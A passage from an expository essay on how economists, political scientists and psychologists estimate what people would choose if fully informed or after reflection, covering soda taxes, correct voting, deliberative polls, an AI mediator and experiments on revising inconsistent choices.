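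For most supermarket products, the experts' choices were much closer to everyone else's. Across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying the national brand by an average of only 2%, and in 93 of them chefs leaned towards the national brand. So the method doesn't always favour the cheaper product. If a chef pays extra for a branded cereal, the equal-tastes assumption implies that it is worth the money to an informed shopper. But cereals differ in flavour and a chef may have unusual tastes, so the assumption is harder to defend for cereal than for aspirin.

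### How much soda an informed household would buy

The equal-tastes assumption matters much more for sugary drinks, because cola has no chemically identical alternative. The economist wants to know how much cola a household would buy, and that depends heavily on how much its members like it.

Allcott and colleagues wanted to calculate the best tax on sugary drinks. Part of the case for a tax is that the drinks cause illnesses that other people help to pay for through insurance. The other part is what economists call an internality, a harm that people do to themselves by mistake. Their overview *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?* (2019) stresses that damage to health doesn't by itself show a mistake, because a person may know the risks and reasonably decide that the pleasure is worth it. So to calculate the tax, they needed to know how much people would drink if they made no mistakes.

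In October 2017 Nielsen gave Allcott and colleagues' survey to members of the same kind of shopping panel, and more than 20,000 people completed it. They answered 28 questions on nutrition, such as which of several yogurts had the least sugar, and got 70% right on average. The 24 dietitians and nutritionists among them averaged 92%. Allcott and colleagues measured self-control by asking how far people agreed that they drank sugary drinks "more often than I should", and scored the answers on a four-step scale from 0 for "definitely" to 1 for "not at all". They also asked how much people enjoyed various drinks, leaving health aside, and how important staying healthy was to them.

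The economists then imagined each household with the dietitians' average score of 0.92 for nutrition knowledge and a perfect 1 for self-control. They call this version the "counterfactual normative consumer". It is a fully informed self of the kind introduced in the first section, but the economists estimate its choices with a regression. They use the purchases of more than 18,000 households to estimate how buying changes with knowledge when reported tastes, concern for health, income, education, other demographic traits and county are the same. They take only the test score from the dietitians and don't use the dietitians' own purchases as the target.

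For nutrition knowledge alone, the calculation is:

ln(s\*) = ln(s) + β × (k\* − k)

Here s is what the household buys now and s\* what it would buy if informed, k is its knowledge score and k\* the dietitians' score, and β is the regression coefficient. In words, we take the logarithm of the household's present purchases and add the coefficient multiplied by the gap in knowledge. (The printed equations in Allcott and colleagues' paper switch the sign of the coefficient between the regression and the prediction. This version keeps the negative sign of the published estimates.)

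Suppose a household buys 100 litres a year and scores 0.72, which is 0.2 below an informed shopper's score, and suppose the coefficient is −1. Closing that gap would lower the natural logarithm of its purchases by 0.2, which multiplies them by e^(−0.2), or about 0.82. If it were informed, the household would buy about 82 litres a year.

The actual coefficient for knowledge was −0.854, which would give this household 84 litres. Self-control works the same way, with a coefficient of −0.825. If the household's shopper "somewhat" agreed that she drank too much, she would score two-thirds for self-control. Closing both the knowledge and self-control gaps would then bring the household down to 64 litres.

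By this method, the average American household would buy 31% fewer sugary drinks if it had a dietitian's knowledge and perfect self-control. Using people's own reports of what they drank instead of their scanned purchases raises the estimate to 37%. Estimated overconsumption based on scanned purchases is also higher among the poor, at 37% for households with incomes below $10,000 compared with 27% for those above $100,000.

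To turn this into a tax, Allcott and colleagues calculated the price cut that would have the same effect as the mistakes. If mistakes raise purchases by 15%, and every 1% off the price raises them by 1.5%, then the mistakes act like a 10% discount. For the country as a whole, they valued the mistakes at 0.93 cents per ounce and the health costs that fall on others at 0.85 cents. They raised the total somewhat because poorer households, whose welfare counts for more in their model, seemed to make larger mistakes. They then lowered it because poorer households buy more sugary drinks and would pay more of the tax. The result was 1.42 cents per ounce, or 39% of the average price. Other assumptions gave quite different answers:

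| Assumption | Best national tax (cents per ounce) |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.42 |
| Uses people's own reports of what they drink | 2.13 |
| Self-control matters twice as much as estimated | 1.93 |
| Self-control matters half as much as estimated | 1.16 |
| Only lack of nutrition knowledge counts as a mistake | 1.00 |
| Nobody makes mistakes | 0.41 |

### Knowing about sugar and liking it less

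People who know a lot about nutrition may drink less soda because they know what it does to them, or because they never liked it much. Someone who dislikes sweet drinks may find it easier to become a dietitian, and someone who worries about her health may both drink water and read about nutrition. If taste or worry explains the difference, a household that learned everything a dietitian knows would still drink more than 82 litres.

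Allcott and colleagues say the key weakness of their approach is the assumption that rules this out. They tried to address it by asking about enjoyment and health. When they left out tastes, concern for health, income and education, the coefficient for knowledge was −1.187 instead of −0.854, so these traits accounted for more than a quarter of the apparent effect. Leaving out the other demographic traits or the county changed the coefficient much less. They take this as some evidence, though far from conclusive, that unrecorded traits don't matter greatly either.

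Adjusting for taste doesn't seem very reassuring, because a rating from 0 to 10 is a rough measure of how much someone likes cola. If a rough measure removed part of the effect, a better one might well remove more. We can learn little about that from county and household size. The estimate could also be wrong in the opposite direction, because the survey covered only two kinds of mistake and people may make others.

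A dietitian's training may also have changed her tastes. Suppose she gave up soda as a student and now finds it too sweet. The regression holds enjoyment constant, so it removes this part of her training's effect, and it is unclear whether it should. Mill would probably have asked whether she could still enjoy soda before letting her judge it. A household that likes soda may also not want to acquire her tastes.

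An experiment could avoid some of these problems by teaching nutrition to a random half of a group and comparing what the two halves bought. Allcott and colleagues cite a 2017 review of nutrition education programmes, which found limited effects on sugary drinks. They point out that the programmes may have been incomplete or easy to forget. But we would also expect limited effects if people who know about nutrition differ from others mostly in their tastes. No comparable result counts against the pharmacist evidence, and the pharmacists passed the test with salt and sugar, so the case that shoppers make mistakes is considerably stronger for aspirin than for soda.

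### The objection to purified preferences

Self-control is a further problem, which would remain even if taste could be measured perfectly. Suppose a woman enjoys a large cola at the cinema every Friday and tells a survey on Sunday that she drinks more soda than she should. Allcott and colleagues take the Sunday answer as the guide to what she really wants. Roughly half of the overconsumption they estimate depends on answers like hers rather than on data from dietitians.

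*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) objects to this general approach. Economists traditionally assumed that people's preferences are stable across contexts, and judged policies by how well they satisfied those preferences. Experiments then showed that choices often change with the context. Many behavioural economists responded by treating the choices that didn't fit as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call this preference purification, and argue that it implicitly assumes each person contains a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell.

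If the woman at the cinema has no such agent inside her, there may be no exact number of colas she would want if her psychology did not affect her choice. Her Friday wish and her Sunday wish are both hers, and both depend on where she is and what she is thinking about. Thoma (2020) calls the version of this argument in Sugden's later book a powerful critique. She also explains that economists find purification tempting because they want to measure people's welfare without imposing their own idea of what is good, and they can't simply defer to people's choices when those choices conflict.

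Infante and colleagues had counted the philosopher Daniel Hausman among the purifiers. He wrote a comment on their paper, and in their reply, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), they accepted that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking. An "Econ" is the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks, and a later article, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, argues that purification doesn't require one. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An economist who uses structural rationality only has to work out which preferences would make the person's attitudes consistent, and doesn't have to believe in a hidden reasoner.

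This answers the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't help much with the cola. The woman could become consistent by giving up the drink or the guilt, and consistency alone doesn't favour either. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, which presents an impossibility result for the approach, classifies the rival methods by how they get from people's behaviour to the preferences that should count. Some assume that those preferences stay the same in every context, and others that the consumer is sovereign. Someone who wants to tax the woman's cola for her own good must make an assumption of this kind, and can't tell from her purchases which one is right.

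Allcott and colleagues have a partial reply. They say that their method still relies on people's own choices and on how much they feel they should drink, and that it leaves room for the pleasure of drinking soda, which much public health research ignores. Their model also lets a policymaker give some weight to a person's wish for a cola now and some to their later regret. They acknowledge that economists disagree about which to respect. The model makes the weights explicit, but someone still has to choose them.

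The objection has much less force against the aspirin study. A shopper who thinks Bayer contains a stronger drug has made a factual mistake, as Ruth might about her train fares. We can say this without supposing the shopper has a second, rational self. A truthful label would also leave the decision to her. A soda tax doesn't leave the decision to the shopper, and it raises the price equally for people who said in the survey that they never drink more than they should.

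## The vote a fully informed voter would cast

Voters can make the same kind of mistake as shoppers who buy Bayer because they think it contains a stronger drug. A woman who wants lower defence spending may vote for a candidate who plans to raise it, because she hasn't heard about his plans. Her vote is a mistake by her own standards, and political scientists have tried to count how often this happens.

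In *Voting Correctly*, Lau and Redlawsk (1997) call a vote correct if the voter would still have cast it with full information about the candidates. This standard idealizes the voter only slightly, since she learns more about the candidates but keeps her values, even if other people find them repugnant. Lau and Redlawsk measured correct voting in two ways.

### Asking the voters again

The first measure comes from a mock presidential campaign on a computer. Participants registered with a party and voted in its primary, which had two or four candidates. Headings about the candidates scrolled down the screen, and participants clicked on those they wanted to read. A heading they ignored might never return, and advertisements periodically interrupted them. The primary lasted about twenty minutes, far too little time to read all 45 items about each candidate. Four such experiments had 595 participants,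 all eligible voters from central New Jersey who were not at college. Most took part to raise money for a voluntary organisation.

After voting, participants saw all the information about two of the candidates and said whether they would keep their vote. About two-thirds kept it, and the researchers counted those votes as correct.

This measure is attractive because the voters themselves decide whether they made a mistake. But someone who chose between two candidates by tossing a coin would have a roughly even chance of keeping that vote, so two-thirds is less impressive than it sounds. Some participants may also have stuck to their vote to look consistent. On the other hand, the candidates were fictional and belonged to the same party, so participants couldn't rely on party labels as they would in a real general election.

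### Scoring votes from a survey

Few researchers can run a mock campaign for every election, so Lau and Redlawsk devised a second measure that uses ordinary surveys. Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk explain the scoring in detail in *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections*. They use the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of voter surveys, to estimate what each voter wants, how much she cares about each matter and where the candidates stand.

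The researchers infer what the voter wants from her own answers about policies, parties and the social groups she feels close to. The surveys rarely include questions about how much an issue matters to her, so the researchers estimate this from how many questions she answers about it. They give an issue a weight of 0 if she has no opinion on it, 0.5 if she has one, and 1 if she can also say where every major candidate stands. Her party identification always has a weight of 1.

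The researchers use survey respondents as their expert panel, choosing those who scored above the median on the survey's factual questions about politics. They set each candidate's position to the average of where these respondents place that candidate.

Suppose a voter, Ellen, has opinions on three issues. Her positions and the candidates' run from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour). Lau and colleagues use a "directional" rule, under which a candidate scores higher for being on the voter's side, and higher still when either of them holds a strong view. For each issue, we can multiply the two positions, divide by 9 to keep the result between −1 and +1, and then multiply by the weight Ellen gives that issue.

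| Issue | Ellen's position | Weight | Candidate A | Candidate B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health insurance | +3 | 1 | +2 | +1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| More defence spending | +3 | 0.75 | −1 | +1 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Stricter environmental rules | +2 | 0.5 | +3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | | **0.75** | **0.58** |

Ellen votes for A, and the measure counts her vote as correct. If the informed respondents had placed A at +1 on health insurance instead of +2, his points for that issue would drop to 0.33 and his total to 0.42, below B's. Ellen's vote would then count as incorrect, even though neither her preferences nor A's plans had changed. The real measure includes party and many other considerations, so a single placement would usually matter less than it does here.

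De la Cerda et al. warn that even professional experts' perceptions of parties can vary with the country they are judging and with the individual expert, which makes party placements hard to compare across countries.

The measure also relies on the informed respondents to judge the candidates, as well as to report where they stand. If Ellen cares about honesty, it uses their average rating of each candidate's honesty. It uses their average rating of the president's job performance in the same way. Lau and colleagues justify this by pointing out, correctly, that nearly everyone prefers honest, competent leaders. But informed Democrats and informed Republicans disagree about whether a particular president has been competent, partly because they disagree about what a president should be trying to do. The average therefore depends on how many of each are in the better-informed half of the sample.

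### Three-quarters correct

By this second measure, Lau and Redlawsk calculated that about 75% of voters chose correctly in the five American presidential elections from 1972 to 1988. Lau and colleagues later found an average of 75.1% across the nine elections from 1972 to 2004, ranging from under 51% in 1980 to just over 85% in 2004. They take this as good news about ordinary citizens, although about a quarter of voters still chose the wrong candidate.

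The figure's reliability depends on how well the survey measure matches what voters say when they have seen all the information. Lau and Redlawsk could compute both measures for the same people in their experiments, and the two agreed in just over 74% of cases, with a correlation of about 0.61. If two-thirds of the votes had counted as correct on each measure, the two would have agreed 56% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.4. The survey measure differed from the participants' own informed judgment in about a quarter of cases, which is as large as the share of real voters classified as wrong on that measure. Some of those voters may well have chosen correctly, and some of the voters classified as correct may have chosen wrongly.

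The voters' priorities also add little. Lau and colleagues checked their scores against how warmly people said they felt towards each candidate. The correlation was 0.46 with the inferred weights and 0.45 with equal weights for everything. When Ruth and Tom were choosing between two apartments, though, the weights decided which one was better. Perhaps voters' priorities matter less when dozens of considerations mostly favor the same candidate, or perhaps the number of questions someone answers is a poor sign of what she cares about.

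Lau and colleagues then asked who votes correctly, using 5,865 respondents from the five elections between 1988 and 2004. With other factors held constant, moving from the lowest to the highest level of political knowledge raised the chance of a correct vote by 20 percentage points, and moving from no party attachment to a strong one raised it by 22. Part of the effect of party attachment seems to be built into the measure. Party identification counts towards the correct answer with full weight, so a strong Democrat's vote for the Democrat is much more likely to be classed as correct.

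A serious third candidate lowered the chance of a correct vote by about 12 percentage points. Some of the votes counted as incorrect may have been strategic, since a voter who likes a third candidate best may vote for his second choice to keep out someone worse. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily tell this from a mistake using the survey. They add that the earlier research reached the same conclusions when it measured how much people liked the candidates instead of how they voted.

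Lau and other political scientists have since applied the idea beyond the United States. *Correct Voting Across Thirty-Three Democracies* (2013) covers 69 elections and finds that knowledge, experience and motivation help people vote correctly, but that features of the political system matter even more. Voters do worse when more parties are running and better when the parties are easy to tell apart.

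### Borrowing the votes of informed people

In *Uninformed votes* (1996), the political scientist Larry Bartels estimated how each person would have voted if well informed, based on how well-informed people with similar demographic traits voted. His method doesn't need experts to place the candidates. It resembles the later calculation of how much soda a household would buy if it knew as much as a dietitian.

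In a simplified form, the model is:

P(D) = F(a + b·x + k × (c + d·x))

P(D) is the probability of voting Democratic, x stands for traits such as age, income, religion and region, and k is political information, from 0 (least informed) to 1 (best informed). F is a function that turns the sum into a probability. The coefficients b show how the traits relate to voting among the least informed, and d shows how those relations change as information increases. To simulate an informed vote, the researcher keeps a person's traits, sets k to 1 and calculates the new probability. Bartels measured k by the interviewer's impression of how well informed the person was. Most later researchers have used factual questions.

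Suppose the model gives poorly informed people from union households a 50% chance of voting Democratic, and well-informed people from union households a 62% chance. Each poorly informed union voter is 12 points away from the informed vote. If there are just as many poorly informed business owners, and they are 12 points away in the other direction, informing both groups wouldn't change the predicted election result. So the model's estimates of individual errors can be large even when those errors mostly cancel out.

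In the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, the average individual deviation from a fully informed vote was about 10 percentage points. Bartels later wrote in *The Irrational Electorate* that actual votes fell about halfway between fully informed votes and coin flips. Because the errors only partly cancelled out, the popular vote differed from the model's prediction for a fully informed electorate by an average of three points, enough to change the winner of a close election. Incumbents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better.

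Scott Althaus applied the same technique to opinions on policy in surveys from 1988 and 1992. He found that the public looked more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would if everyone were equally well informed. *The Impact of Information Effects* (Althaus 2010), a chapter of a book first published in 2003, connects this work with the unsuccessful attempts by students of politics since Marx to tell when people's opinions conflict with their interests. Some of them thought they could identify a group's interests without asking its members what they wanted, whereas the simulations rely on the wishes of the group's better-informed members.

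### Which parts of the voter stay the same

The two methods give different answers about which party gains from voters' mistakes. Lau and colleagues estimate that if everyone had voted correctly between 1980 and 2004, Democratic candidates would have received about six points more on average, while Bartels's figures imply almost two points less. The two sets of elections overlap only partly, which may explain some of the difference, but the methods are also based on different idealizations.

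A poor man might oppose higher taxes on the rich. Lau and Redlawsk keep his party and his opinions, so a candidate who shares his view on taxes scores well. Bartels keeps his income, age, religion and similar traits, but gives him the vote of informed people who share them. If most of those people vote for higher taxes, his informed self probably would too, even though he now opposes them.

Bartels objects that Lau and Redlawsk take voters' existing views as given, although those views may be mistaken. He cites Gabriel Lenz's analysis of the 2000 election, in which privatising part of Social Security, the public pension system, was a major issue. By election day, people's views on privatisation closely matched their votes, but few people seem to have changed their vote because of the issue. Mostly they learned where their preferred candidate stood and adopted his position. A person who does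 this will tend to vote correctly by the survey measure, because it compares her opinions with those of the candidate she took them from. This is a serious problem for the measure, and better questions about the candidates wouldn't fix it.

Bartels's own method has a different weakness. It relies on the same equal-tastes assumption as the aspirin study, but the assumption is less likely to hold here. A union member who reads about politics every evening may hold stronger views about equality or authority than a colleague who doesn't, and she may have held them before she started reading.

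Bartels compares people who share many traits, but no list of demographic traits is likely to capture all of this. Improved fit is also weak evidence that information causes the difference. Household size should have little to do with how people vote, but adding the number of adults in the household to the model instead of information significantly improved its fit in surveys from three of five elections between 1992 and 2008.

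The researcher also has to choose which traits to hold fixed. Suppose a poor evangelical voter lives in a state where informed poor people mostly vote Democratic and informed evangelicals mostly vote Republican. Her estimated informed vote will shift towards the Democrat if the model includes income but not religion, and towards the Republican if it includes religion but not income. Including both is more sensible, but the researcher must then decide about education. If education is one of her fixed traits, the model compares her with well-informed people who had as little schooling as she did, and there may be few of them. If it isn't, the model assigns her the politics of graduates along with their knowledge. Adding values such as egalitarianism would help with the union member, but only if learning about politics doesn't change those values.

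Bartels has a reasonable reply to part of this. He was originally arguing against the claim that uninformed people can use shortcuts, such as endorsements and party labels, to vote as if they were informed. If they could, informed and uninformed people with the same traits should vote alike, and they don't. This finding still counts against the claim, though less strongly if the two groups have different values. It doesn't show that any particular voter would be better off copying an informed person.

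"Informed" people may also be wrong about the facts. Bartels reports that in a 1988 survey, most strong Democrats said inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. In 1996, most Republicans said the federal deficit had grown under Bill Clinton, although it had shrunk from $255 billion to $22 billion. He adds that such errors are often most common among people who are generally well informed about politics. They seem to learn what leaders on their own side would like to be true. This casts some doubt on his simulations, which treat these people's votes as the informed ones, and on the survey measure, which relies on them to judge the president's performance.

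Political information usually comes from people who want something. Candidates have reasons to be vague about their own plans and clear about their opponents' failures, and a person who follows a campaign closely absorbs much of this slant along with the facts. The mock campaign avoids some of the problem by giving every participant the same complete file, but the researchers decided what went into it.

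An experimenter could separate the effects of knowledge and values by informing a random group of citizens and comparing their votes with those of a similar, uninformed group. Organisers of deliberative polls do something close to this when they give ordinary people briefing materials and time to discuss them. The organisers still have to decide which facts to include, and a voter who distrusts their selection may not accept the result as her own informed opinion.

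## What people choose after thinking for longer

A deliberative poll uses real informed voters instead of simulated ones, so nobody has to estimate people's informed opinions from other people's votes. Participants' final answers are considered judgments, which a researcher can use as the standard for judging their initial answers.

### Deliberative polls

The American political scientist James Fishkin devised deliberative polling. Organisers survey a random sample of the population and invite them to an event that usually lasts a weekend. They send everyone a briefing booklet with the main facts and the arguments for and against each proposal. At the event, participants discuss the proposals in small groups, each with a trained moderator, and agree on questions for experts with opposing views. The groups don't try to reach a consensus. At the end, each participant answers the original survey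 again in private. In the better-designed polls, a control group also answers the survey both times but doesn't attend the event.

In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought just over 500 registered voters to Texas for America in One Room, an event where they discussed topics including immigration, health care and the economy. At the start, 79% of the Republicans wanted undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries before applying to live and work in the United States legally. By the end, 40% did. Democrats became less supportive of some of their own side's more expensive proposals. A control group of more than 800 people changed little, so the week's news and answering the same survey twice probably don't explain the shift.

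The comparison doesn't show which part of the weekend changed people's minds. Some Republicans may have learned something about immigration law that mattered by their own standards. Others may have softened their answers because they had spent two days with likeable people who disagreed with them. We might count both as good reasons to change one's mind, but only the first resembles Ruth discovering the price of her train ticket.

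It also matters who writes the briefing booklet. Usually the organisers draft it, and an advisory committee drawn from competing sides checks it for balance. This helps prevent a one-sided booklet, but the committee still decides which proposals to discuss and which arguments deserve space, and an argument that both sides dislike may never reach the participants. A booklet on immigration that begins with wages could lead to a different discussion from one that begins with families, even if every sentence in both were true. The final survey therefore shows what these people think after reading this booklet and questioning these experts. The organisers could measure the booklet's effect by giving randomly chosen groups different booklets, each approved by a balanced committee, and comparing the results.

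### When an AI system mediates

Bringing people to Texas for a weekend of deliberation is expensive, and several research groups hope that AI systems can make deliberation cheaper. Some systems manage the conversation, for example by dividing speaking time. Others help write the group's conclusions. The best known of these is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues introduced in 2024. Researchers have since discussed it as a possible mediator for much larger groups.

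Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes. The members then rank the best drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the system revises it. A round on one question takes about fifteen minutes.

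Participants endorsed these statements more than statements by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But a person can approve of a statement because it is vague, or because it mentions her point, without having reached a better view of the voting age. The predictions could also be less accurate for people who write poorly, and the drafts would then suit them less well. In the experiments, the system gave minority opinions roughly proportional weight at first, but more than proportional weight after the round of criticism. An organiser might welcome or correct this, and either decision would influence what the members consider next.

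### Showing people their own inconsistencies

Psychologists and economists have run experiments in which participants need much less briefing. The researchers ask people to make several choices, point out that some of these break a rule of rational choice, and let them choose again. If someone changes her answer, her first choice was a mistake by her own later judgment.

Imagine two raffles with 100 tickets each. You will receive one ticket at random, and in each raffle you can choose the safe or the risky prizes.

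| | Tickets 1–20 | Tickets 21–25 | Tickets 26–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raffle 1, safe | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Raffle 1, risky | £1,500 | £0 | £1,000 |
| Raffle 2, safe | £1,000 | £1,000 | £0 |
| Raffle 2, risky | £1,500 | £0 | £0 |

Many people choose the safe prizes in the first raffle and the risky ones in the second. The statistician Leonard Savage argued that this is a mistake. Within each raffle, tickets 26 to 100 pay the same whichever option you choose, so they shouldn't affect your decision, and the first 25 tickets offer the same choice in both raffles. The French economist Maurice Allais thought the pattern was reasonable. In the first raffle you can be certain of getting £1,000, and that certainty is worth something in itself, while in the second you will probably win nothing anyway and might as well try for more. When Allais put choices like these to Savage in 1952, Savage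 broke his own principle. He later changed his answer and said he had corrected an error.

Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, tested whether other people would do the same. They had 29 people make choices of this kind and then read an argument against what they had done. Those who had broken the principle read Savage's argument, and those who had followed it read Allais's. When they chose again, they still broke the principle more often than not. The sample was small and the money was imaginary, but a later experiment at the University of Osnabrück found much the same with 147 people and real prizes. At first, 60 of them broke the principle. After reading the argument for it, 32 of the 60 followed it and 28 still broke it. But of the 87 who had followed the principle at first, 33 broke it after reading the opposing argument, so the total went from 60 to 61.

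In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck reached a conclusion much closer to Savage's. They first showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, six rules of rational choice in abstract form, using coloured circles to stand for lotteries. For each rule, participants decided whether to have a choice made for them by that rule or to choose for themselves, possibly with real money at stake. About 85% accepted each of the standard rules, but only about 10% accepted reversed versions of them. The participants then chose among actual lotteries, and those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, they saw each accepted rule on one screen with the lottery choice that broke it, and could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

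| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choice to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Removing an option you rejected shouldn't change your choice | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Mixing both lotteries with the same third one shouldn't change your choice ("independence") | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
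| Changing a prize that both lotteries share shouldn't change your choice (as in the raffles) | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Reversed versions of the rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining conflicts, participants made some other change. When participants resolved a conflict between their choices and a standard rule, they usually kept the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck take this to mean that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, but they don't claim that all are.

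For choices like the raffles, the two experiments' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. In Ohio, 55% of the violations ended with a choice that fitted the rule, and in Osnabrück 53% of the people who had broken it changed their minds and followed it. There were very few conflicts in Ohio, so the match may be a coincidence. The Osnabrück experimenters also argued with the people who had followed the rule, and persuaded many of them to abandon it. Nielsen and Rehbeck had no reason to show a conflict to someone whose choices already fitted her rules. Researchers who ask only rule-breakers to reconsider will learn how many of them decide to follow the rule, but not how many rule-followers would abandon it after hearing the best case for doing so.

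Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the Ohio data one rule at a time to see whether people revised their choices to fit a standard rule more often than to fit its reversed version, since some people may follow any rule they have just accepted. They found a clear difference for only the first two rules in the table. They found none for independence, either in the laboratory or in Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online experiment with 500 people. Some of the other comparisons involved too few people to detect a real difference reliably. Bayle and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 451 people, using the rule about rejected options. Participants corrected 21% of their violations of the standard rule and 7% of their violations of the reversed one. This supports the original finding for that rule, but 51% of the participants had accepted the reversed rule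 at the start, which suggests that many of them didn't understand what they were accepting.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may leave their violations of independence alone either because they reject the rule or because they can't see how it applies to their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment on independence offers a little evidence about which explanation is right. It included puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, which psychologists use to measure how readily people reflect. People who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their lottery choices as to drop the rule (36% against 17%), while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either (27% against 30%). The people who were better at reflecting were therefore not the ones who sided with the rule, which is some evidence against the view that people accept independence once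 they think clearly.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tried to make the rules easier to see by breaking independence into six simpler ones. Each requires a person to give the same answer when a choice is presented in two different ways. Under one of them, for example, a 50% chance of a 50% chance of a prize should be as good as a plain 25% chance. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments for retirement, then showed them pairs of their own choices and asked whether it made sense to answer the two the same way or differently. The students could change one choice, both or neither. About half the pairs already matched, so that students couldn't infer from the question alone that something was wrong.

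Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and repeated the procedure. They revised 46% of the pairs that conflicted and 1.9% of the pairs that matched. Their choices conflicted in 22.4% of the cases where a conflict was possible at the start, and in 8.4% by the end of the second visit. Their average willingness to take risks didn't clearly change, so the procedure doesn't seem to have pushed them towards either safe or risky investments.

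One kind of inconsistency did not become less common, however many reminders the students received. Some of them chose differently at age 50 when the screen also showed, in grey, how their investments might have turned out but hadn't. Under the simple rule, what might have happened is irrelevant. Benjamin and colleagues treat this inconsistency as an exception to their conclusion that most violations were mistakes. A person who could have been rich may well feel differently about a modest pension, and it isn't obvious that feeling this way is a mistake.

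Students rarely changed matching pairs, which shows that they didn't revise their choices just because someone asked about them. But this doesn't fully rule out that they were trying to please the experimenters. Two different answers on the same screen look like an error, and a student who wants to seem sensible will know to make them match. The strongest evidence that students weren't only trying to look consistent is the exception, because a student with only that aim would have removed that inconsistency too.

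All this concerns whether a person's choices are consistent. Ruth, like the woman who regretted her Friday cola, couldn't use consistency alone to decide which of two conflicting answers to give up.

### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

Considered judgments take time, and people expect to be paid for that time. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), the AI researcher Owain Evans and his colleagues hoped to save most of it. A developer would collect many quick judgments and a few slow ones, then train a model to predict what people would say if they thought for longer. If this worked for preferences, a system could recommend what a person would want after thinking for a week, without her having to do so.

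They collected quick and slower judgments on two tasks: comparing quantities that people could only estimate roughly, and deciding whether politicians' statements were true. They then tested several standard prediction methods, but concluded that their datasets had serious limitations and that testing the idea properly would require better ones.

If extra time changes few answers in such data, a model can score well by repeating the quick answer, without learning anything about deliberation. If many answers change, some of the changes come from guessing or lapses of attention, which no model could predict. To separate those from the effect of thinking, a researcher would need several slow judgments from the same person on the same question, and these cost too much to collect. The researcher can at least check whether a politician told the truth, but with Ruth's two jobs, the researcher would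 have only her slow judgment and could not tell whether she had thought well that week.

### Does longer thought settle down?

Some evidence suggests that thinking for longer does not bring each person steadily closer to one answer, even for very simple preferences. If so, it matters more exactly when researchers ask. In *The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, 2009), students rated things like Chinese characters, paintings and jellybeans, and rated them again 40 to 50 minutes later. Some were told to think hard about their reasons, and others to go with their gut feeling. In the first experiment, the deliberators' two ratings of a character differed by an average of 7.9 points on a 50-point scale, compared with 5.8 points for the others. In the jellybean experiment, a third group had no instructions and was about as consistent as the group that relied on gut feeling.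 So deliberating seems to have made people less consistent, rather than gut feeling making them more so.

This is weak evidence about serious reflection. The first experiment had 32 participants, and its deliberators spent less than five seconds on each character. Dijksterhuis also proposed the theory of unconscious thought, whose main effect later failed to appear in a much larger experiment. Still, Nordgren and Dijksterhuis's explanation is plausible. People who look for reasons may find different ones each time, and so weigh different features. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis also point out that consistent judgments can be bad, since someone who rates apartments by the number of electrical sockets in the kitchen will give the same answer every time.

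The retirement investors became more consistent when they thought again, but they could see two of their choices side by side and had to ask whether these fitted together. The jellybean tasters did not see their earlier ratings. Extra thought may therefore help when people use it to compare their judgments, and have little effect or do some harm when they only look for more reasons. Ruth might benefit more from looking back at what she said on Monday than from spending another evening listing the advantages of B.

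Professional philosophers have spent years thinking about their subject. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral dilemmas to more than 300 of them and to larger groups of other people. In some of the dilemmas, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one person, or pushes a man in front of it. People who consider the push first tend to judge the diversion more harshly than people who consider the diversion first. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers later endorsed.

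In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether more careful thought would reduce the effect. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case, but this didn't reduce it. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these issues or already had a stable opinion. The delay was short, so a philosopher who spent a month on the question might still escape the effect. The results for experts are harder to dismiss, because many of them had presumably spent years on these issues.

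Order effects are a particular problem for using considered judgment as a standard. Random errors tend to cancel out if we ask often enough, but the effect of the starting point may not. Two people with the same values could think carefully about the same arguments, heard in a different order, and settle on different answers, while each felt that she had thought the matter through.

### The stopping problem

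Ruth prefers A on Monday morning and B after her evening with the chatbot. Suppose she goes back to A after visiting both offices on Thursday, then changes to B a month later after talking to her sister. The stopping problem is that if a researcher uses her considered judgment as the standard for Monday's choice, whether that choice was right depends on when he treats her deliberation as finished.

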